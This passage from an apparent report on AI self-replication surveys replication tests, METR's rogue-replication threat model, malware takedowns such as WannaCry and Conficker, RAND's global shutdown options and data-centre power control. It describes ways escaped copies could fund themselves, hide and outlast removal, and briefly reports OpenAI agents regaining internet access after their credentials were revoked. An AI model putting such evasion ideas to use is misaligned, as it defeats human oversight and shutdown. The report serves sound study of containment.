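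*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives more figures. On an isolated network of eight machines, GLM-5.2 installed a model on all eight in four runs out of five and on seven in the other. The installed model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2, so this too was a case of a stronger model installing a weaker one. Notes on past errors, passed from one generation to the next, raised the success rate of installation from 45% to as much as 84%. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security steps to simplify the tests.

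| Test | Help the agent received | Steps tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Its own files on the same machine | Starting a second copy | 50% and 90% of trials |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | A separate exercise for each skill | Single steps | Passed the threshold in 15 of 20 families |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | The address of a weak server | End to end, after finding the target | 0–33% with own weights, up to 81% with another model's |
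| Toronto worm, 2026 | Ready-made copying tools | End to end | About 37% |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | A simplified, isolated network | End to end | All eight machines in four of five runs |

None of these tests involved a leading closed model stealing its own weights from a defended data centre and then surviving outside it. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report released with the model. Air and colleagues cite it as showing that the model could find and exploit real flaws and break out of a sandbox, an enclosure for testing software, but the model did not move its weights or create a copy of itself.

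Companies now have less reason to test whether their models can replicate autonomously. Anthropic once treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it from the relevant thresholds by 2026. By then, OpenAI had moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release. The timing seems odd, because the measured ability was rising fast when both companies made these changes.

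### Would a scattered population be easy to shut down?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, is the most influential analysis of what might follow an escape. It considers AI agents that nobody controls, that obtain their own computing power and that multiply into the thousands or millions. METR had thought it might find a decisive barrier to this, but it didn't.

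METR calculated that AI agents that captured 5% of one common kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use the money to buy chips through companies set up for the purpose, or to buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then used for inference. The income estimate assumes that the agents would do well against many criminal competitors and that police and banks would react no more strongly than they do now.

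The remaining barrier was shutdown by the authorities, who could find and disconnect the whole population if it ran in one rented data centre. But the agents could divide themselves among many small, hidden groups of machines. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that agents competent at known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of these groups. The authorities could easily switch off any group they found, but finding one would not necessarily lead them to the next, and the surviving groups could replace what had been lost.

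Unauthorized copies become easier to find as they do more, because fraud and attacks on other computers leave traces. Copies that stay hidden and do nothing pose little danger. Large purchases of computing power also go through a fairly small number of sellers, who could check their customers better than they do. But nobody controls every sale or rental of an eight-chip machine, and fraudsters have for decades run active businesses that are hard to close. Governments could probably limit the number of copies well before they could eliminate them.

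The tests of 2026 strengthened METR's case in one respect, by showing that agents can now copy a model to a new machine, often within an hour. They provide almost no evidence about whether agents can earn money or hide for months. Landymore nevertheless quotes Palisade's director as warning that the world was rapidly nearing the point "where no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. A criminal's worm would be just as scattered as a runaway agent's copies, so for shutdown the main difference is that police might arrest the criminal, though even then the copies would keep running.

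Zhou and Freeman describe a population of copies that would be extremely hard to switch off because it has no central point, but it might also be very weak. In a separate demonstration, they divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 television boxes costing $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻, it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If breaking into a device and setting it up took 50,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the boxes would need about a day and a half. This fits the researchers' expectation that such a population would take days to double.

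They also considered a network of two million hacked devices, the size reached by a real network called Kimwolf. It could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output equal to about 40 H100s. At the rental prices above, renting that much computing would cost $100 to $160 an hour. These copies could still do harm by attacking other devices, but they would be poorly suited to running a large research project or outthinking a government.

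### Growth and removal

Whether a population of copies grows or dies out depends on two rates. Let *N*<sub>0</sub> be the number of running copies at the start, *s* the rate at which each copy makes new ones and *d* the rate at which people remove copies, both per day. If the rates stay constant, the number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>(*s* − *d*)*t*</sup>.

Suppose that *s* = 0.2, so ten copies make about two new ones a day, and that *d* = 0.1. The population then grows at a net rate of 0.1 a day and doubles in about 7 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1). If defenders raise *d* to 0.3, the net rate becomes −0.1, and a thousand copies fall to one in about 69 days (ln 1,000 ÷ 0.1).

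This is more encouraging than the recall of a published model, where a single holder who kept the file could undo the recall. The defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy at once. They have to keep this up for more than two months, which is a long time for several governments and companies to sustain an effort.

If removal starts late, there are many more copies to remove. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. With *s* = 0.2 and no removal during those 10 days, each copy becomes about seven.

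Nobody has measured either rate outside a laboratory, and laboratory speeds are a poor guide. In tests by Air and her colleagues, agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. If every copy made another each hour, one would become nearly 17 million in a day. A model that needs a data-centre chip would run out of machines it could get into long before that. The formula leaves out this limit. In practice, *s* would fall as the easiest targets ran out or their owners repaired them. It could also rise for a while if copies passed on what they had learned, as they did in Anthropic's test.

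The assumption that all copies are equally easy to remove is more dangerous. Suppose that 10 of the thousand copies are well hidden, so that *d* is only 0.1 for them and 0.3 for the other 990, with *s* still at 0.2. The total falls from 1,000 to about 200 over the first 23 days, then starts to rise. By day 69 the 990 have fallen to one, and the 10 have grown to about 10,000. A falling count is therefore weak evidence of success unless someone also checks whether the remaining copies are as easy to remove as the earlier ones.

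Chance also matters when there are few copies. In the simplest random version of the model, a population that starts with *n* copies and has *s* greater than *d* still dies out with probability (*d*/*s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, a population that starts with one copy dies out half the time. If it starts with ten, the probability is less than one in a thousand. Early removal helps so much because a small population may still die out by chance.

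The formula also counts only running copies, so *N*(*t*) could reach zero while *C* still contained a stored set of weights.

Defenders have been removing hostile software from other people's computers for decades, so past experience can partly show how high they could push *d* in practice.

### How long hardware will limit spread

The biggest models need eight large accelerators, and few machines can hold them, which keeps *s* low for these models. That protection weakens as the same ability becomes cheaper to run. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. In their example, repeated by Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about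 $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question.

A 13-fold annual fall would cut the rented machine's daily bill of $480–$770 to $37–$59 after one year and $3–$5 after two. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold, the daily bill would be $19–$31 after two years. An agent would find that amount much easier to earn or steal, and a victim would be much less likely to notice it.

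Price is an imperfect guide to the hardware a model needs, though. A company can cut its price per question by accepting a smaller profit or by serving many users from the same chips. Neither helps a lone copy, which still needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Cheaper chips also explain only part of the fall in price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of performance has been falling about six times as fast as the price of computing. Spread depends most on how soon a smaller model can do what only a large one could do before.

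Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Small models also improved in the replication tests, where Qwen3.6-27B, running on one data-centre chip, did better than Qwen3.5-122B had done on two newer and faster ones. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in their tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate.

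The gap between a leading model first being able to do something dangerous and a model running on a gaming computer being able to do it may be somewhat longer than the estimated year. Small models tend to do better on tests with short questions than on long tasks in which one mistake spoils the rest, and replication is a long task. But it would be rash to plan on a gap of much more than two years.

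The number of machines would then hardly limit the spread of copies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its recent work, includes an estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models. Most of those chips will be in guarded data centres, where an unauthorised copy would have to displace work for paying customers, whereas home computers are less closely guarded.

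Defenders benefit from falling costs as well. Tabarrok points out that leading models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability, so people who have them keep an advantage over those who rely on open models. A hospital could have a strong model watch its network all night for the same few dollars a stray copy would need to keep running. Someone at the hospital would still have to install it, and the owners of old television boxes will probably never install one.

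## Stopping software that has already spread

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI system from thousands of strangers' computers, but defenders have plenty of experience with malware (hostile software). They almost never had help from its authors, and no single party could reach all the infected machines. They have often managed to stop the harm, but they have been much less successful at removing the software, and some of it still runs years after its authors abandoned it.

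### A worm and its accidental kill switch

On Friday 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry spread around the world through a flaw in Windows. It encrypted the files on each infected computer and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The auditors classed 46 of those trusts as disrupted but not infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice came too late.

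Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, stopped the worm that afternoon without realising it. He explained the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) that he had run a copy in a test environment and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain, as he had done with several thousand others in the past year, and pointed it at a sinkhole, a server that logs incoming connections. Researchers use sinkholes mainly to count infected machines and warn their owners.

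WannaCry tried to connect to this domain before doing any damage. It quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the files and went on spreading. An employee at first told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption. To check, he ran the program again, and nothing happened. Then he blocked the domain on his test machine, and WannaCry encrypted his files.

Hutchins thinks the worm's authors meant the check to detect researchers' test environments, some of which answer requests for any domain, real or not. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions another theory, that the authors wanted a way to stop the worm themselves. It also points out that researchers routinely register such domains, so somebody was bound to register this one; the luck was that registering it stopped the worm.

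The worm had by then been spreading for at least six hours. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), Kryptos Logic's chief executive told Congress that the worm might have affected 1–2 million systems in that time, far more than the usual figure. He was extrapolating from later traffic, and his company had some interest in a large number. The switch did not help computers whose files WannaCry had already encrypted.

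The kill switch also worked only while the domain was reachable. Attackers tried to knock Kryptos Logic's servers offline, at one point with Mirai, a large network of hijacked devices. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) puts the number of attacks thwarted by December 2017 at about 900 million, many of them repeated attempts from the same addresses. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports that almost 640,000 internet addresses in 194 countries contacted the domain in one later week. WannaCry was still on machines behind those addresses and could have started encrypting their files if an outage had cut them off from the domain.

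The switch also did not stop versions without the same check. By 15 May somebody had released one that used a different domain, which Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) says the company also registered. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover*, published more than two years after the attack, reports over 12,000 variants in circulation. All 2,725 that the company analysed bypassed the switch altogether. Nearly all the variants it had found were also broken, so they could spread but not encrypt anything. If the people who altered the worm had kept the encryption working, Hutchins's domain might have delayed further damage by only a few days.

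In August 2019 alone, Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts by infected computers to spread some version of WannaCry. In a sample from late 2018, it saw the original version only 40 times, although hundreds of thousands of addresses contacted the original domain. A copy that reaches the domain quits before it tries to spread, so Sophos's customers would rarely encounter one.

### Botnets with and without a centre

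Unlike WannaCry, much malware needs instructions after its release. The computers it infects form a botnet, a network that follows instructions from whoever controls it. How hard a botnet is to stop depends largely on how it receives those instructions.

In the simplest botnet design, every infected machine contacts a central server. Defenders who seize that server or its domain cut the owner off from the whole botnet without touching the infected machines. Owners therefore try to keep changing where the machines connect. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, did this with lists of domain names. Infected computers tried 250 new, random-looking names every day, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The owners could send new orders by registering just one of those names, so defenders had to block all 250.

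Researchers worked out how the program generated the domain names. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked each day's names in advance. The group mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March let the botnet's owners reach part of it and install a new version. That version generated 50,000 names a day across a hundred endings such as .com, and infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another.

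The longer list made perfection much harder. Suppose that defenders block each name with a probability of 99.99%, independently of the others. The chance that they leave no gap on a given day is

0.9999<sup>250</sup> ≈ 97.5%

for the old list, and

0.9999<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 0.7%

for the new one. They would miss about five names on an average day, though the owners would still have to find one of them and register it.

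ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's domain names, described a containment period of nearly a year. The botnet's owners did make some money in April 2009, when they used it to sell fake antivirus software to close to a million people. Police in several countries later arrested people connected with the scheme. But the owners lost control of the botnet and abandoned it.

The Conficker Working Group reported in 2010 that its greatest failure had been cleaning up infected computers. After six years, nearly a million were still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to warn people and help them remove infections, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on Conficker. The worm disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an owner was no longer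 worth cleaning up, although the infected machines could still attract other malware.

Police also tried to clean the infected computers in the case of Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a service that installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its servers, so infected computers began connecting to servers that the police controlled. US officials had counted more than 1.6 million of these computers in less than a year. The German police used the connection to distribute an update that removed Emotet on 25 April. The removal was unusually thorough and eliminated most of the copies, but police had not caught everyone who could make new ones. In November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure, another botnet began installing Emotet again.

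A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize. Each machine keeps a list of some of the others, and orders pass from one to the next. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, examines a botnet called Mozi, which has spread since 2019 among routers, video recorders and other household devices. Each device infected with Mozi lists 128 others and stores a copy of the program, which it can copy to the next device it infects. An earlier study counted up to 1.5 million infected devices in total.

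In late 2023, either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that killed the program and installed itself instead. Nearly two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, although many people had called the update a complete takedown. Earlier studies had found averages of 10,000–20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so by this measure the update may have removed only about a quarter of the active population. The studies used different methods, and the true effect could be larger. Either way, Mozi has survived with nobody maintaining it, infecting new devices through the same old flaws about as fast as it loses others.

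Even this network has some structure that defenders could use. Mohammed and colleagues identified a set of long-lived "supernodes" that hold it together. If defenders could persuade the owners of these devices to remove them, that would probably damage the network more than removing the same number of devices at random.

### Software built to have no operator

Mozi lost its operator by accident or abandonment, but some developers deliberately build software that nobody can control afterwards. The clearest examples are on blockchains, which are shared records that thousands of independently owned computers keep synchronized. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. If its author leaves no way to change it, the contract is immutable, and anyone who pays the fee can use it as long as the blockchain runs.

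Tornado Cash is a set of contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter the main contracts. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. The usual website then went offline and the issuer of one digital currency froze funds held in the contracts, but the contracts kept working. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer to more than five years in prison, but he could not have switched the contracts off, even under a court order. Later that year a US appeals court ruled that the immutable contracts were not property that the Treasury could sanction, and in March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

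People can still override an immutable contract if enough of them agree. In June 2016 an attacker drained tens of millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. The following month, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved the money to where its owners could reclaim it. A minority kept the original record going, and it still runs as Ethereum Classic. The coverage condition applies here too, because those who agreed to the change could alter only their own copies of the record.

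A large language model is far too big to run on a blockchain like Ethereum. An AI agent could keep its money and some of its rules there, but the model has to run on ordinary hardware. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, which works on Ethereum, tried another way of putting an agent's credentials out of human reach. They ran the agent's program in a sealed area of a processor, where only the program had access to the password for its social media account, so its makers could not take the account back at will. Reading or changing the program would mean breaking that seal, but the machine's owner can stop the program by turning the machine off.

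An agent's designer could guard against that by paying several companies to keep spares or by splitting the work among many volunteers' machines, but most of the parts would still have an owner.

| Part | Who could stop it | What might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable contract | Nearly everyone who runs the blockchain, acting together | A version kept by those who refuse |
| Website through which people use it | Web host or domain registrar | Direct use of the contract |
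| Hosted model that an agent calls | Model provider | The agent, with an open-weight model |
| Program in a sealed processor | Owner of that machine | Spares on other machines |
| Agent's money | Exchanges, and issuers that can freeze their currency | Payments in currency that has no issuer |

"No operator" therefore means that nobody has special powers over the software. The people who own the machines can still turn them off, but a sealed program makes it harder for them to know that they should. A cloud company that can't see inside a customer's program has to rely on complaints, payments and network traffic.

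### What would be different with AI

Cleaning up large AI models that have spread might go considerably better than cleaning up Conficker did. WannaCry and Mozi were small programs that could run on an old PC or a cheap router, and a slightly slower machine might be the only symptom. A large model needs scarce hardware and leaves more traces. The owners of eight-chip machines are also much easier to contact than the owners of a million home computers, and more likely to notice that something is using their machines.

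On the other hand, Hutchins stopped WannaCry because every copy ran the same fixed check and kept acting on the result after he had bought the domain. A capable AI system could notice that its copies were shutting down and remove the check. People needed about three days to release a WannaCry version with a new domain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also needed about three days to get back onto the internet after the company revoked their credentials, and nobody had tasked them with surviving removal. A more capable system might get round each new obstacle within minutes, while the Conficker Working Group had to coordinate its response across dozens of organisations.

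Cutting off communication would also achieve less. The main success against Conficker was blocking the commands its infected machines were waiting for. A copy of a capable model doesn't need commands, because it can work out its next step itself. If defenders blocked the links between copies, the copies could no longer coordinate, but each could continue whatever it was doing. Defenders can neutralise a botnet by disabling its central control, but they would have to deal with these copies one machine at a time, which is the part of the job they have historically done worst.

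### RAND's three global options

If removing the copies one by one is too slow, the remaining option is to act on all of them at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to do this for RAND. He assumed an AI that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He chose options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He therefore left out cutting power to particular data centres, which is a local measure.

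#### Electromagnetic pulse

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, whose first, very fast component induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. Near its maximum the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a piece of wire 1 centimetre long would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

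which can permanently damage small electronic components. The intention would be to destroy the computers that the AI runs on, or at least the equipment that supplies them.

The computers might survive the pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, which would cut those 500 volts to 50, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity that would also help. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. Long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so the power grid could be badly damaged while the servers inside a data centre were unharmed. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

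Coverage is poor as well. A bigger bomb does little to strengthen the field once it is near its maximum, and exploding it higher up spreads a weaker field over a larger area. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong field, more than 75% of the maximum, over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

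15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations,

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The attack could easily harm people more than the AI. They would lose electricity, telephones and computers just when they needed them to fight whatever remained, and the AI might have backups or shielded machines. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met at once, especially worldwide. If people knew where the important machines were, they could cut the power to them instead.

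#### Shutting down the internet

The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt such a shutdown.

One method uses the border gateway protocol, through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If the very large networks that form the backbone of the internet all withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. No complete public list of them exists. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

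The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack. The main problem is that software can use the addresses directly, and a capable AI could store them. At the top of the system are 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The operators would also have to shut down the servers' duplicates, nearly 2,000 in all. Because other computers keep copies of recent answers, Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. The shutdown would also block lookups of the domain that keeps any remaining original copies of WannaCry from encrypting files.

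The third way is to physically disable parts of the internet. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks to one another, and undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents. The load is uneven, and Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and private links between large companies would still carry some traffic, and a complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

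All three would do enormous harm, because hospitals, banks, traffic control, power companies and armed forces depend on the internet. Even a perfect internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would keep running on their own machines, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

#### AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools into the same computers as the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for and delete copies of the rogue AI. Both would have to break into computers, and the vermin would also have to change themselves to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them.

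Simple precursors of the hunter/killer already exist. Mozi's kill switch was a program that removed another program and took its place. In 2003 a worm called Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its traffic also overloaded some of the networks it was cleaning. Vermeer has no estimate of what the new tools could achieve, since nobody has built them. Digital vermin would take computing power from everyone using the infected machines, not only from the rogue AI. He would like them to have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

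Hunter/killer AI presents a harder dilemma. If people restrict it enough to be sure of controlling it, it may lose to an unrestricted rogue AI, but if they give it similar freedom, they may end up with two rogue systems. The hunter/killer AI's main advantage would be hardware, because defenders could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on hacked devices. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

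He suggests that the options might work better in layers, for example with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter/killer that spreads through the internet can't do so once the internet is shut down. He adds that even a layered response might fail.

These judgements are preliminary, based on published research about pulses and networks and on assumptions about an AI that does not yet exist. Much of the case against an internet shutdown depends on the AI being able to reroute its traffic. A weaker system might not manage this, and a shutdown could then work rather well. But a weaker system would also be easier to remove by ordinary means, and would hardly justify cutting off every hospital in the world. The options therefore make sense only against an AI strong enough to have a good chance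 of surviving them.

Vermeer's conclusion does not rule out every global shutdown, because he excluded responses that required lengthy coordination during the crisis. If governments and companies agreed on a plan beforehand, the people who control the affected machines could shut them down locally at about the same time. The Conficker Working Group, which formed about two months after the worm appeared, shows that such cooperation is possible and that two small mistakes can partly undo it.

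### An attack without a known attacker

Before anyone can choose among these measures, they have to know that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might handle that problem. RAND ran it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials. Each group played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

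At the start of the game, unidentified attackers had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players had to recommend a response. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

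The players made incompatible recommendations depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government will find it very hard to ask China for that help a week after mobilising its forces against it. The players therefore put a high value on being able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly and on having a private channel to Beijing before such an emergency.

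In the time condition, a week spent on attribution counts toward *T*(decide), and the agents in the exercise used that week to spread. A week is fairly realistic, since OpenAI took about as long to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. A foreign government might take longer to say that an escaped model was its own.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described. That is weak evidence about real AI systems, because the designers had written the spread into the scenario. The players' difficulties with shutting down equipment are more informative, because the designers had told them to assume the rest of the world was much as it was in 2025. Players in every group wanted to turn off the robots, vehicles and control systems most at risk, but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which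 systems were in use or how to shut them down safely, and they would have needed the cooperation of the manufacturers, some of them foreign. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephones and networks that people would use to organise the response.

The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots and drones. But they had no list of which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

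## Physical control of power, buildings and chips

The officials in RAND's exercise had no list of what to unplug first, though for a large data centre the list is short. AI systems run on chips that need electricity and cooling, and large numbers of chips need a building, which has an owner and an address. Physical reach is the ability to stop a machine by acting on its chips, its building, or its supply of electricity and cooling. It doesn't depend on the machine's software, so an engineer who knows where the right circuit breaker is and can get to it can stop an agent even if the agent has taken over every administrator account.

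### From the power line to the chip

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts receives its electricity over high-voltage lines. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and the power then passes through the operator's switchgear into the building. Cables carry it to the halls and then to the racks (the metal frames that hold the servers), where a power supply in each server feeds the chips. If the outside supply fails, batteries take over at once and last for a few minutes while diesel generators start.

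| Where someone makes the cut | What stops | What may keep the model running | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Power from outside | Batteries, generators or a power plant on the site | Utility or grid operator |
| Grid supply, batteries and generators together | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings | Data-centre operator |
| One hall or rack | The machines in it | Software that restarts the model on other racks | Data-centre operator, or a tenant with staff there |
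| One server or chip | That machine | The same software | Cloud company, by hand or remotely |

"Pulling the plug" usually means cutting grid power, the first row of the table and the least effective option. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres, together drawing about 1,500 megawatts, to switch automatically to backup power almost simultaneously. Engineers install this equipment so that customers don't notice the loss of the grid, and it works the same way whether the cause is a fault or a government order. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without their grid connection, and call a grid cut at best a weak backstop.

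The fuel would eventually run out. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so this data centre would use

100,000 kW × 0.25 litres/kWh = 25,000 litres an hour.

A two-day fuel reserve would be 1.2 million litres, and each 35,000-litre tanker that got through would add 84 minutes of running time. Police could stop the tankers by blocking the road, but the site could still run on its reserve, so *T*(execute) in the time condition would be two days. A site with its own power plant could keep running longer. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre in Memphis, so somebody would also have to close the gas pipeline.

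The US government has already asked data centres to leave the grid, but it meant them to keep running rather than shut down. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning, according to Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.

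People inside the building can act much faster. Many data halls have an emergency power-off button, meant mainly for firefighters, that cuts all power to the room, including battery power. Stopping the cooling also works, since densely packed chips overheat within minutes and shut down to avoid damage. An engineer who can keep the generators from starting can usually also reach the servers, so cutting the grid supply is mostly useful when the operator refuses to cooperate or nobody can get in.

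The developer often owns none of this equipment. At the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle runs the machines and sells their computing power to OpenAI. Anthropic relies heavily on data centres and chips belonging to Amazon and Google. Either developer would have to ask another company to cut the power to its model. Google is an exception because it owns many of its data centres and designs its own chips, though it still buys electricity from utilities.

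This arrangement gives more parties a way to stop the model. Oracle could shut down the machines at Abilene without OpenAI's consent or any knowledge of the weights. It would also be harder for one unwilling or compromised company to keep a model running. The drawback is that a building's operator knows which racks a tenant rents but usually not what runs on them, and the cloud company knows which account is using a machine but not necessarily what the account's agent is doing. Without that information, the operator can only stop everything the tenant has there.

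### How concentrated the machines are

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues published a survey of 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated covered only 10–20% of the total computing power of such machines. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the survey, and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The largest machine, Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of electrical power.

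These shares have no doubt shifted since, but the United States still seems to be well ahead. David Feith of the Hudson Institute testified in June 2026 that China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, and that its quality is lower. He was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had a reason to stress the importance of chips, but executives at several Chinese AI companies have also called the shortage of advanced chips their main constraint.

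Chip production is even more concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, as of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors, and only Samsung and Intel could also make them. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make even the somewhat older generation of advanced chips.

Concentration reduces the number of parties who have to agree. If ten companies own 90% of the machines, agreement from those ten can bring most of the world's AI computing within *R*(*W*). Big sites are also hard to hide. Training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Colossus draws 2,000 times as much, which both the electricity meter and an infrared camera on a satellite would detect, though neither would show what the machines were computing. Ansari notes that electricity use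 alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling, and that no published study gives an error rate for trying.

However, a shutdown has to cover every copy, and these figures show only where most of the chips are. Colgan and colleagues note that serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. An eight-chip machine that can hold a very large model draws about 10 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car. The concentration of chips therefore helps a shutdown most before the weights leave the large sites.

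### Finding the hardware in an emergency

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They think governments may act only after a serious incident, so in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* they list what authorities would need in an emergency.

Authorities would first have to find the hardware. They might trace an agent through its internet address, or look for text with the statistical marks of a particular model. At best, this would lead them to a few data centres. If the copies are on home computers or a botnet, Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking them down could be "effectively impossible".

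While the search went on, authorities would try to keep the system from spreading. Cloud companies, financial services and freelance work websites could require customers to prove they are real people. Defenders could look for and fix weaknesses in important computers beforehand. Governments could also run publicity campaigns asking people not to help a rogue AI, which might offer to pay them for the use of their computers.

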